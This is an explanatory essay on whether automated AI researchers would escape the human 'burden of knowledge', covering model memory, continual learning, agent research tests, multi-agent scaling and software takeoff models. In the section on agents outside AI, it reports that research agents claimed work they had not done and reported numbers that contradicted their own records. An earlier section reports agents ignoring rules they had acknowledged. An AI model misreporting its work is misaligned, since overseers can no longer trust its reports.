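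Even this may have little to do with the burden of knowledge. The study detects AI help with writing, and a co-author whose main contribution was good English is easier to replace than one who knows a different field. Younger researchers may also be more willing to use AI. Zhang and colleagues describe their findings as associations and warn against concluding that AI replaces collaborators.

However, the study left out single-authored papers, so it would have missed the largest effect if AI had allowed some researchers to do without co-authors altogether. It cites work by Matsui that found a rebound in single-authored papers in several disciplines, which would fit that possibility. Other research it cites suggests the opposite, with AI-related resources shifting towards larger teams.

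AI could also increase the burden on human researchers. Wilton expected it to take months to work through the proofs in the October release, and the paper on the zeta function alone is 199 pages long. A mathematician who wants to build on these results now has more to learn. She can ask an AI system to explain them, but to understand them herself she still has to learn at human speed.

### From theorems to AI research

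Mathematics is a demanding test of whether AI can escape the burden of knowledge, because the subject is old, its results build on one another, and the Soviet episode provides some of the clearest evidence that the burden affects its human researchers. A system that can reach the frontier of mathematics can probably also learn the published literature on AI. But escaping the burden may be less of an advantage in AI research. Lu and colleagues' career data suggest that people can enter that field fairly easily, and if so, the burden holds them back less.

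The success in mathematics may not fully carry over to AI research, because mathematics suits a system that learns from text. A published proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it, while a paper about training a large model often omits know-how that its authors gained by practice. Mathematical knowledge also lasts because, as djbinder notes, a theorem stays proved. In AI research, a method that worked well last year may be no use with this year's models.

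The model also worked on clear targets, because people had spent decades deciding which mathematical problems were worth solving and stating them precisely. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician who responded to the October release, pointed out that working out which conjectures are good is part of the job. An AI researcher has a broad goal, such as making training cheaper, and has to decide which of many possible changes deserves an experiment. Wide knowledge might suggest more candidates, but it doesn't provide the resources to test them.

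A theorem about an operation that AI relies on may still not improve AI. For example, the October release's catalogue lists a faster way to multiply matrices (large grids of numbers), the operation on which neural networks spend most of their computing time. The theorem is about how the number of steps grows as the grids become extremely large. Earlier algorithms of this kind save time only on grids far bigger than any that AI developers use, and the new one is probably no different.

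## What would AI researchers still have to learn?

A sceptic could accept AI's success in mathematics and still argue that automated AI researchers would swap the human burden of knowledge for one of their own. A model's weights can store only a limited amount of knowledge, they contain nothing that people discovered after training ended, and the training text omits much of what researchers learn by practice.

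All of this costs something, but the cost is a rising burden only if it grows as knowledge accumulates. In Jones's model, the depth of knowledge must also grow faster than people's ability to pay for learning it. We can apply the same test to a developer who pays for an AI system's learning.

### How much fits in the weights?

In work first released in 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented facts to measure how much the models could store. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, where a parameter is one of the model's weights and a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. But storing that much took 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, according to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). With only 100 exposures, the models stored 1 bit per parameter.

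Later estimates differ. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random data, which has no patterns and so can only be memorized. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also used data without patterns, but found a capacity between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter. In both studies, capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

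Even by the low estimates of capacity, a large model has plenty of room for one field's literature. Suppose each of the 100,000 papers in the previous section's example contains 1,000 facts worth keeping, and each fact takes 20 bits. The whole literature then comes to 2 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, it would take up a thousandth of a model with a trillion parameters.

Repeating papers during training is a bigger constraint than storing what they contain. If every paper had to appear 1,000 times, this field would take up five days of a 100-day training run, and 20 such fields would take up all of it. In practice, important facts appear in many papers, so the model needs fewer passes through each. The newest and least-cited results, which are often at the research frontier, don't have this advantage.

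In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested how well models recall facts that few people write about, such as when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. The test had 1,400 questions, with answers chosen so that a model could not work them out by reasoning. Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in size. Recalling more obscure facts therefore takes a model several times larger. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify a researcher whose work had 10 to 50 citations.

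Better training methods do not seem to have helped models recall rare facts. Recent models recalled them no better than older models of the same size, although models' general abilities per parameter double every three and a half months, according to an estimate Li cites.

The stock of facts grows while each parameter holds no more than before. This suggests a rising burden, but a researcher needs to memorize few of these facts, and an agent can look up a founding date in seconds. Methods and explanations matter more, and models have become much better at fitting general skills into fewer parameters. Li also left AI researchers out of the test because their work is unusually common in training text, so models probably recall the literature on AI better than these results suggest.

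Larger models are also not always slower. Many current models, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their weights to process each token. Li found that recall depended more on the total number of weights than on the number in use. Developers can therefore improve recall by adding weights, without raising the cost of running the model as much as if it used them all for every token.

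### Findings that arrive after training

Developers normally freeze a model's weights when they release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that developers may collect feedback and train a new version, but the model learns nothing from its users until they release that version. Anything discovered in the meantime has to reach the model through its context or wait for more training.

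That wait depends partly on how long training takes. In July 2025, Emberson and Edelman of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported that training runs for the largest language models had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. They expected runs to stop getting longer around 2027, at about nine months, because a longer run would produce a worse model than one started later with better algorithms and chips.

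A simple calculation gives almost the same limit. Suppose that progress makes each month of training more valuable at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run that must finish on a given date has to start *L* years earlier, using the algorithms and chips of that time. Its total value is proportional to

L · e^(−gL)

which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimated that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same money. That makes *g* about 1.4 (ln 3 + ln 1.35), and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

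If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead, the best length would fall to 4.6 months. With faster progress, more happens each month, but the best run is shorter. At the best length, algorithms and chips together always improve by a factor of e, or about 2.7, during the run. So if the training text predates the run, the finished model is behind by the same amount of progress however fast the field moves.

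An agent can read a new paper on the day it appears by searching for it and loading it into its context. This takes little compute for one agent but a lot for many. Suppose 30 new papers, or about 300,000 tokens, matter for a project. Training a model on them 1,000 times would require processing 300 million tokens, after which every copy of the model would have them in its weights. If a million copies each read the papers once instead, they would have to process 300 billion tokens. On this rough count, using context takes less compute than training only when there are fewer than about 1,000 copies, though developers can narrow the gap by saving the processed text and reusing it.

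Long contexts also require a lot of computation. In the standard design, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. An agent whose context is nearly full usually writes a summary and continues from that. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that such summaries do the same job as the notes an agent saves for later, since both pass compressed information to a future copy of the agent. The post predicts that both will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

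### Can a model keep learning?

Ideally, a model would add each new finding to its weights as it worked, which researchers call continual learning. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material can damage what the weights already store.

Models forget less when some of the old training text is mixed in with the new. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) describes experiments in which models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters absorbed new text this way with almost no loss. Training on specific tasks has caused more trouble. In models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, it eroded reasoning, reading comprehension and knowledge of particular subjects, and the damage was greater in the larger models. Some of this loss was recoverable, because the model had stopped applying knowledge that its weights still held.

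Another option is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. This protects the model's existing knowledge, but Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it works only for small updates.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods for teaching a model with 8 billion parameters three tasks in sequence: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and answering questions about biology. One method repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. With this method, the model's finance score rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, then fell nearly all the way back after the biology stage. Only a form of self-distillation, which trains the model to stay close to the behaviour of an earlier version of itself, finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

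That stability is also a drawback, because a researcher has to drop beliefs that turn out to be wrong. In a second test, the model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. The distillation methods struggled to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, adapted best but was sensitive to errors in the reward.

These results come from a small model, and frontier companies may have better methods. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that learning in the weights could be closer than most people assume. But even if continual learning stayed unsolved, AI researchers could avoid a growing burden, because a developer can always retrain them from scratch on old and new text together. Retraining is expensive, but it limits the cost of forgetting to the price of a new training run.

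### What papers leave out

More training on published text wouldn't teach AI researchers the tacit knowledge that the text omits. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* gives examples, such as how to debug an experiment or how to tell whether an unexpected result is an error or a discovery. Learning this is part of why research training takes so long.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues more generally that models become good at what they practise, and that for most skills the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of people doing the work. A model can write well about the strategy of a board game and still play it badly. Making models learn more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. Reed doubts that simulation can replace the missing examples, because an AI system that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether it is getting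 better at it.

Reed mainly argues against the idea that automating AI research would quickly produce superhuman ability at everything else. He treats coding as an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. If AI research is mostly coding, his argument hardly applies to it.

Much of AI research has this advantage. An agent can change a training program, run it and see within hours whether the model learns faster. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which agents beat human experts at measurable tasks like this, including speeding up the training of a small language model. AI companies can also get practice data for AI research more easily than Reed expects them to in other industries. For drone designs or sales campaigns, they would need customers to share records of the results, but their own staff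 produce records of AI research every day, including failures that are never published.

Measurable feedback doesn't guarantee success, though. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures on how often its agents completed research tasks without help. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only about 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Engineers can measure the speed of inference code very precisely, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain the lower success rate.

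The other reply to Reed is that copies can share experience. If one copy of a model learns why an approach failed and that lesson is stored in its weights, the developer can give it to every copy. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* goes further and suggests that scientists could publish an agent with each paper, so that readers could ask it what the researchers had tried and why.

Written notes are a less reliable way to share lessons. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by Epoch AI in which leading models wrote down what they had learned after each round of a complex board game but had not improved after 30 rounds. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested agents on chains of tasks in web applications, where notes did help. An agent that kept a written playbook did better than one without it, though both did worse as the chains got longer.

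### Two papers nobody had read

To find out how agents cope with research that has no fixed target, Kirgis and colleagues devised "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked researchers who had written the paper to review the agent's result as if for a conference. The agent could not have learned the answer in training or found it online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem.

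They used two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data fed to a model for tables no longer resemble its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own computing, a separate budget for experiments, and full web access.

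The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty machines. Their first hypotheses were similar to the authors' early ideas, so they apparently understood the field well enough to get started. But the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned to explore for about 42 hours but stopped after five. AI reviewers then repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, often for the reasons the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

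Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents misjudged time because they had learned from human writing. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, which no person can do, and hardly any of its training text describes working that way. If this is right, AI researchers need some practical knowledge that no human could have written down.

The agents also lost track of instructions. They acknowledged rules about exploration time but later ignored them, and both final papers exceeded the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to "context rot" as the agents' software condensed their earlier work.

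Access to the web didn't ensure thorough reading either. The agents' papers cited 16 and 36 works, while the originals cited 52 and 69. But the agents' literature searches impressed the reviewers, so the agents may have found more than they used.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and were also co-authors of the evaluation. The team discloses that some of its core members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. To check whether the choice of model mattered, the team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent used up its whole budget in just over two days but otherwise failed in much the same ways.

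### When the model already knows the answer

Newer tests use stronger models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test that comes close to separating a lack of knowledge from a lack of skill. Agents had to invent a way to further train a language model that had already learned from text. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method human researchers published in 2026, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Some agents had never seen the SDPO paper, others had apparently memorized it, and one was given its text.

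| Model | Access to the SDPO paper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gains, after adjusting for slower training |
| Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apparently memorized | Best score, from a partial copy of SDPO, but short of the original |
| Fable 5.1 | Apparently memorized | Tried SDPO and dropped it after several bad results |
| Fable 5 | Full text in its context | Short of the original |

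Harrison's argument assumes that a system that has read every publication could add to the field. In this test, agents that had read the relevant publication couldn't fully reproduce its result. The clearest case is Fable 5.1, which abandoned a method that published human research had already shown to work. Someone with more experience of such experiments might have suspected a mistake in the implementation.

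The comparison holds the agents to a high standard, because Owen and Bye chose SDPO, a successful method, after it was published. Most human attempts to invent a training method presumably do worse. This makes the first two results less surprising, but it doesn't explain why agents that had the paper fell short.

Agents have similar trouble outside AI. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test based on unpublished ideas for follow-up studies, mostly in physics, chemistry and materials science. Scientists at American national laboratories supplied the ideas, along with conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agents claimed work they hadn't done or reported numbers that contradicted their own records.

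Choosing what to try is a separate skill from carrying it out. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models did well on broad directions but much worse on specific approaches. The comparison measures agreement with human researchers, so it could penalize a good idea that nobody had pursued.

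Some of this judgement seems learnable from data. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI had generated from their own papers. A model with 14 billion parameters, trained on these ratings, predicted scientists' judgements up to 27% better than leading models did. It was about as consistent with the scientists as human peer reviewers are with one another. The scientists came from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, so the method may not work as well for AI research. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own, and a model trained on their ratings could learn the same preference.

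### Which of these costs grow with knowledge?

The storage needed grows with the stock of knowledge, but storage is currently getting cheaper faster than the stock is growing. If a literature doubles every decade, it grows by about 7% a year, while chips improve by 35% a year for the same money. The cost of storing the literature then falls by about a fifth each year. It would rise only if the literature doubled in less than 2.3 years.

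Automated researchers might produce findings that fast. In a software-driven takeoff they would also have a fixed supply of chips, so cheaper hardware wouldn't help. Even so, if a developer set aside a tenth of a trillion-parameter model's capacity for the field in our example, the field's literature could grow a hundredfold before filling that space, and agents could look up whatever didn't fit.

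New findings enter the weights after a roughly fixed amount of progress, rather than a fixed number of months, but the number of papers behind that progress may grow. If easy ideas run out, each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last, so agents have more to look up between training runs. Of everything agents have to learn, this reading is the most likely to behave like a true burden of knowledge, and it would be worst for agents whose contexts hold only a small share of the new papers.

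Checking whether an idea is new also takes more work as the literature grows, though agents already search well. Much practical know-how, by contrast, concerns current models and chips and loses its value when they change. Researchers have to keep renewing it, and the effort this takes depends more on how quickly the technology changes than on how much people have already discovered.

Poor research judgement looks like the most serious limitation today, since agents fell short even when they were given the paper. These tests provide no evidence that this limitation gets worse as knowledge accumulates, but they cover too short a period to rule that out. A developer would also need to train good judgement into a model only once, since its copies would share it.

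## Would many AI researchers pay in coordination instead?

Human research teams have grown partly because no single member knows enough to do the whole job. Copies of one AI model start with the same knowledge, so a copy that came up with Ted Hoff's idea for the microprocessor would presumably also know what Federico Faggin knew about turning it into a chip.

Developers still have reasons to run AI agents in teams. The most obvious is speed, since ten agents can try ten things at once. A single agent also has only one context and one stream of actions, as Zhan, Song and colleagues point out in *Agensh* (2026). In a team, one agent can keep the code in its context while another keeps the experimental results, and a new agent can check a conclusion it had no part in reaching. These specialists differ only in what they have recently read, and a developer can create them or shut them down in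 seconds.

### What teamwork costs agents

An agent can't pass everything in its context to another agent, because that would leave the second agent no room for its own work. The first agent has to write a summary instead, which loses detail. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "coordination tax".

Human teams face a similar burden. Under Brooks's law, the effort spent on communication grows with the square of team size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 100 people form 4,950. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends the law to teams of people and AI. The software engineer Fred Brooks, who proposed the law in 1975, also pointed to the time experienced staff spend teaching newcomers. Copies of a model avoid most of that teaching, but they still have to keep track of one another's work.

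If each of 100 agents wrote a 500-token report every hour and read everyone else's, each would read about 50,000 tokens an hour and fill a million-token context in 20 hours. With 1,000 agents, that would take two hours. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this growing amount of reading as one reason why large teams of agents do badly. This reading load resembles the burden of knowledge on a small scale, but it depends on the number of agents working rather than the amount of knowledge in the field, so a developer can reduce it by using smaller teams.

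In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for Brooks's effect in teams of 1 to 32 coding agents. Teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent. The experiment didn't measure the quality of the software, so it doesn't show whether these teams were also the most productive.

### A limit on how much research a lab can use

A manufacturer who doubles her workers, machines and land can at least double her output by building a second identical factory. Doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee double the output, because a second team adds almost nothing if it only reproduces the first team's blueprint. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from this difference. The article summarizes *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, a paper by Trammell, who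 is head of economics at Epoch AI.

The usual growth models allow for some waste when more researchers work at once. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the number of researchers to the power of three quarters, so doubling it speeds up progress by a factor of 1.68. This is the same as setting the duplication term in Jones's model, σ, to 0.25. But the same rule implies that a million times as many researchers would make progress about 32,000 times as fast, doing a year's work in 17 minutes. As a correction, the paper suggests that AI researchers might divide up the easiest tasks first, so that each further doubling of their number helps less.

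Trammell thinks that at any given time there is a ceiling. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to design, install and test several rounds of changes. He therefore makes effective research effort, *E*, the smaller of two quantities:

E = min(R, P)

*R* is raw research effort, such as the number of AI researchers a lab can run. *P* is the amount of effort that the lab's parallelization technology lets it use at once. This technology includes anything that helps researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results, such as an accurate simulator of the factory or software for managing teams of agents. If a lab has a million AI researchers but can use only 50,000 at once, a second million adds nothing to the effort it can use, while a 10% improvement in parallelization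 technology adds 10%.

In a software-driven takeoff, the number of AI researchers grows as the software improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases according to how fast the ceiling rises. To illustrate, suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but makes the next doubling take 50% more work. Suppose also that the first doubling takes 12 months and the lab is already at its ceiling.

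| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of efficiency | Time for the second doubling | Time for the first ten doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 months | 45 months | An explosion, as in the usual models |
| 70% | 10.6 months | 73 months | A slower explosion |
| 50% | 12 months | 120 months | Steady exponential growth |

In the top row, the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, so it makes no difference. In the middle row, it rises more slowly than their number but faster than the work gets harder, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In the bottom row, it rises only as fast as the work gets harder. Automation could still raise the growth rate, because the lab may be able to use more effort than it could with human staff, but growth wouldn't keep accelerating. With these numbers, a ceiling that rose by less than 50% would make each doubling take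 longer than the last.

Trammell accepts that historical data can rule out an explosion, since his model doesn't predict one either if software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown. But he thinks the data can't show that one would happen, because human labs have usually run short of researchers before reaching the ceiling, so their history contains little evidence about how fast the ceiling can rise. His argument applies only to adding researchers, and automation could speed up research in other ways, such as by making each AI researcher more capable.

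### Steps that have to wait

Part of the ceiling comes from what Trammell calls serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Each step of a training run starts from the weights the previous step produced. Researchers also often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. If a project needs 20 experiments in sequence and each takes three days, the project will take 60 days however many agents work on it. More agents can run more projects at the same time, but shortening any one project requires faster chips or better methods.

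Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the size of this limit. If 5% of the work has to happen in sequence, 100 agents can finish about 17 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish more than 20 times as fast. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some problems, including parts of mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, consist mostly of steps that depend on earlier ones.

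A lab with plenty of chips could try to avoid waiting for results by running the follow-ups to every possible result in advance, but the number of experiments grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each experiment has ten possible follow-ups, finishing three steps in the time of one takes 111 experiments, and finishing six takes 111,111.

The rest of the ceiling comes from coordination, where Trammell expects AI researchers to do much better than people. New copies can start with the same weights and context as existing ones, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. A lab might go from using 1,000 people productively to using 100,000 AI researchers. But it can make this gain only once. When bringing in a newcomer takes almost no time or effort, it can't get much easier, so the next hundredfold increase has to come from better ways of organizing the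 work.

### Where more agents stopped helping

Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period. Several experiments come close to this, though most use problems from outside AI research.

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using six sets of tasks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams with a lead agent scored 81% higher than single agents in financial analysis, where agents could look into news, company filings and operations separately. In a planning game based on Minecraft, where each step depends on earlier ones, teams whose members didn't communicate scored 70% lower than single agents. Across all tasks and team types, teams did about as well as single agents on average. In tests with up to nine agents, one Google model did best in teams of seven, and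 a stronger one peaked at a smaller size in teams without a leader.

These results are only partly relevant to Trammell's question, because Kim and colleagues kept total computing fixed at an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. Each agent in a larger team therefore had fewer tokens to think with, and doubling the team roughly tripled the number of exchanges. The comparison shows how well teams use a small amount of computing, but in a software-driven takeoff, better software would let a lab run more agents without making each one think less.

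Later experiments gave each added agent its own computing power. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues used a fairly small model to run agents for 12 hours on tasks that a program could score, such as speeding up code for graphics chips. Zhan and colleagues gave agents six hours to rebuild well-known programs from scratch. Qi and colleagues tested agents on tasks that included mathematical proofs and contradictions hidden in software manuals. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) covers four tasks, including research on training nanochat, a small language model.

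| Study | Task | Agents | Did more agents keep helping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four scored tasks | Up to 100 in one team | No. Scores on all four fell between 64 and 100 agents |
| Zhan and colleagues | Rebuilding pandoc, a document converter | 1 to 1,024 | Yes. The software passed 33.9% of tests with 1 agent, 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024 |
| Qi and colleagues | Mathematical proofs | 1 to 128 | Not much beyond 16, with just under 60% solved |
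| Qi and colleagues | Finding contradictions | 1 to 128 | Yes. Agents found 4.1% with 1 agent, 29.4% with 16 and 50.9% with 128 |
| *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* | Research on training nanochat | 1 and 4 | No. Four agents in parallel did no better than one |

Wang and colleagues got more out of 100 agents by splitting them into ten separate teams of ten. The best of the ten teams scored 8–30% higher than a single team of 100. Across all 12 of their tasks, it also scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 agents working alone. Sharing notes raises the score that a team can expect, while running several teams gives the developer several results to choose from. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *N* results is roughly

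μ + σ√(2 ln N)

when *N* is large. A single large team produces one result, so it gets no benefit from choosing the best. The benefit also grows slowly. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises the expected best only from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above the mean.

Developers can therefore keep AI teams small, which employers of people often can't do. A jet engine that draws on 30 disciplines needs many human specialists, even if large teams work badly, but one AI model could in principle cover all 30. Developers who run many small teams do need a way to recognize the best result. Wang and colleagues had a program to score every attempt, but most open-ended research has no such program.

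Zhan and colleagues' teams kept improving as they grew to 1,024 agents, but each doubling added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and only 1.4 points after that. Larger teams were also faster. The software passed 30% of the tests after 30 minutes with 128 agents and after 90 minutes with eight, so 16 times as many agents were only about three times as fast. Some agents in the largest team specialized in merging other agents' code, much as people do in large software projects, although nobody had given them different roles. The task suited a large team because an existing program has many features that agents can copy separately, whereas a research question rarely comes with such a clear list of parts.

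Better organization made a large difference in Qi and colleagues' experiments. In two older designs, agents received everything the others shared, and teams of every size found at most 7% of the contradictions. Qi and colleagues' own system, ScaleMAS, lets agents search a shared store that returns only a few messages at a time, so the amount each agent reads doesn't grow with the team. The search favours messages that other agents have cited. Without this preference, the accuracy of eight agents on a web-research task fell from 60.0% to 40.8%. ScaleMAS is a parallelization technology, and it suggests that the ceiling can sometimes rise a long way in one step.

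The evidence from AI research is thinner. Four agents did no better than one on nanochat, although they scored 21% higher on a programming-contest problem. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), four agents that shared notes compressed a program for recognizing handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, smaller than the best human version. But the paper also found that agents working separately could do better when computing was scarce or progress was hard to measure, as is often the case in AI research. *AutoScientists* (2026) found that nine agents were not the best number for every task, and recommends running no more agents than the available computing can supply with experiments.

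*AIRA_2* (2026) proposes a formula for AI research agents in which performance depends on the logarithm of the number of agents times the logarithm of the time they have. If a shorter deadline halves the logarithm of the time, a lab has to roughly square the number of agents to compensate, for instance from 100 to 10,000. But the formula assumes that enough agents could reach a perfect score in any length of time, however short. Trammell disputes that assumption, so even a close fit to results from small teams wouldn't tell us whether there is a ceiling on what more agents can achieve in a fixed time.

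Much larger groups have produced impressive results. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. One agent would have needed about 100 years to work as many hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) discuss this proof in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. In their own runs, they gave agents a topic or a whole field and told them to keep making progress. In a few weeks, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas of theory. Neither case shows where adding agents stops helping, because nobody repeated the work with fewer of them.

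Gusev and Bernal Neira soon had more results than they could read, and they estimate that a full review would take months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. An automated AI lab would face the same problem unless its agents could judge one another's work well enough to decide which results to build on.

### Copies that think alike

AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test in which a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges is equally correlated, a standard formula for the number of independent votes is

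n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them. Nine judges are worth two votes if ρ is about 0.44. With the same correlation, a million judges would be worth only 2.3.

Similar agents also waste effort by searching in the same places. Suppose 100 agents each choose one of 100 research directions. If they choose at random, they will cover about 63 directions. If each has an 80% chance of picking one of the same five favourites, they will cover only about 23. The agents can avoid this by claiming directions on a shared list, which would let them cover all 100. Qi and colleagues found that independent agents repeated one another's searches, so doubling the number of agents roughly doubled their total work. With the shared store, eight agents needed only 5.4 times as many steps as one agent on the web-research task.

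A shared list doesn't help the copies find a direction that none of them would think of. Trammell suggests that even if every copy of a model were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists' use of AI was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics, apparently because it drew them towards areas with plenty of data. Automated researchers might drift in a similar direction, since they do best where feedback is plentiful. But the scientists in the study chose topics with their own careers in mind, while a developer can assign topics to AI researchers. Many of the papers also used older machine-learning methods to analyse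 data, so they are weak evidence about the ideas a language model would propose. And a narrower range of topics across the natural sciences needn't mean a narrower range of ideas within AI research.

The main reply to the worry that models are too similar is that developers can make them differ. Trammell agrees that copies are much less varied today than human teams, but he expects developers to make them more varied eventually, by training them on different material or letting them learn from different experience. Gusev and Bernal Neira have already had models from two companies check each other's work.

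So far, simply mixing models hasn't helped much. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web-research task. Teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while mixed teams without a lead agent scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model. This is a weak test of whether different ways of thinking help, because many teams combined models of unequal ability.

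Making AI researchers more varied would also give up some of the advantages of copying. With ten different models, a developer would have to train each new finding into ten sets of weights instead of one, though that would still be little training per copy if the ten models supplied a million AI researchers.

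## How would escaping the burden change takeoff forecasts?

In a software-driven takeoff, better software lets a developer run more AI researchers, but each further improvement takes more research than the last. Forecasters usually summarize this balance in one number, the returns to research (*r*), which they estimate from the work of human researchers. If research gets harder partly because people learn slowly, *r* would be higher for AI researchers than those estimates.

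### How the loop speeds up or fades

The standard model describes software by its efficiency, *A*, which is the amount of useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. Apart from a constant factor, efficiency grows at the rate

growth rate of A = S^λ · A^(−h)

*S* is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve 74% faster. The exponent *h* sets how fast ideas get harder to find. If *h* is 1, the same researchers improve software only half as fast once its efficiency has doubled. Bloom and colleagues call this exponent β, but here β already stands for the value of breadth in Jones's model.

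With human researchers, *S* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research, *S* is the computing power devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out. On fixed chips, *S* therefore doubles whenever *A* doubles, and the growth rate becomes

growth rate of A = A^(λ − h)

If λ is larger than *h*, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. That is the same as saying that *r*, which equals λ/*h*, is above 1. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − *h*, which has the same threshold but otherwise takes different values.)

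Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the loop with a computer that can run one AI researcher. The AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the computer can run two AI researchers. Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows, and *r* is 0.63. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, so that the second takes three, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. Then *r* is 1.71, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite within eight months.

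Real software would reach physical limits long before that, and Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must eventually fall to zero. But progress can be fast even when *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in just under a year.

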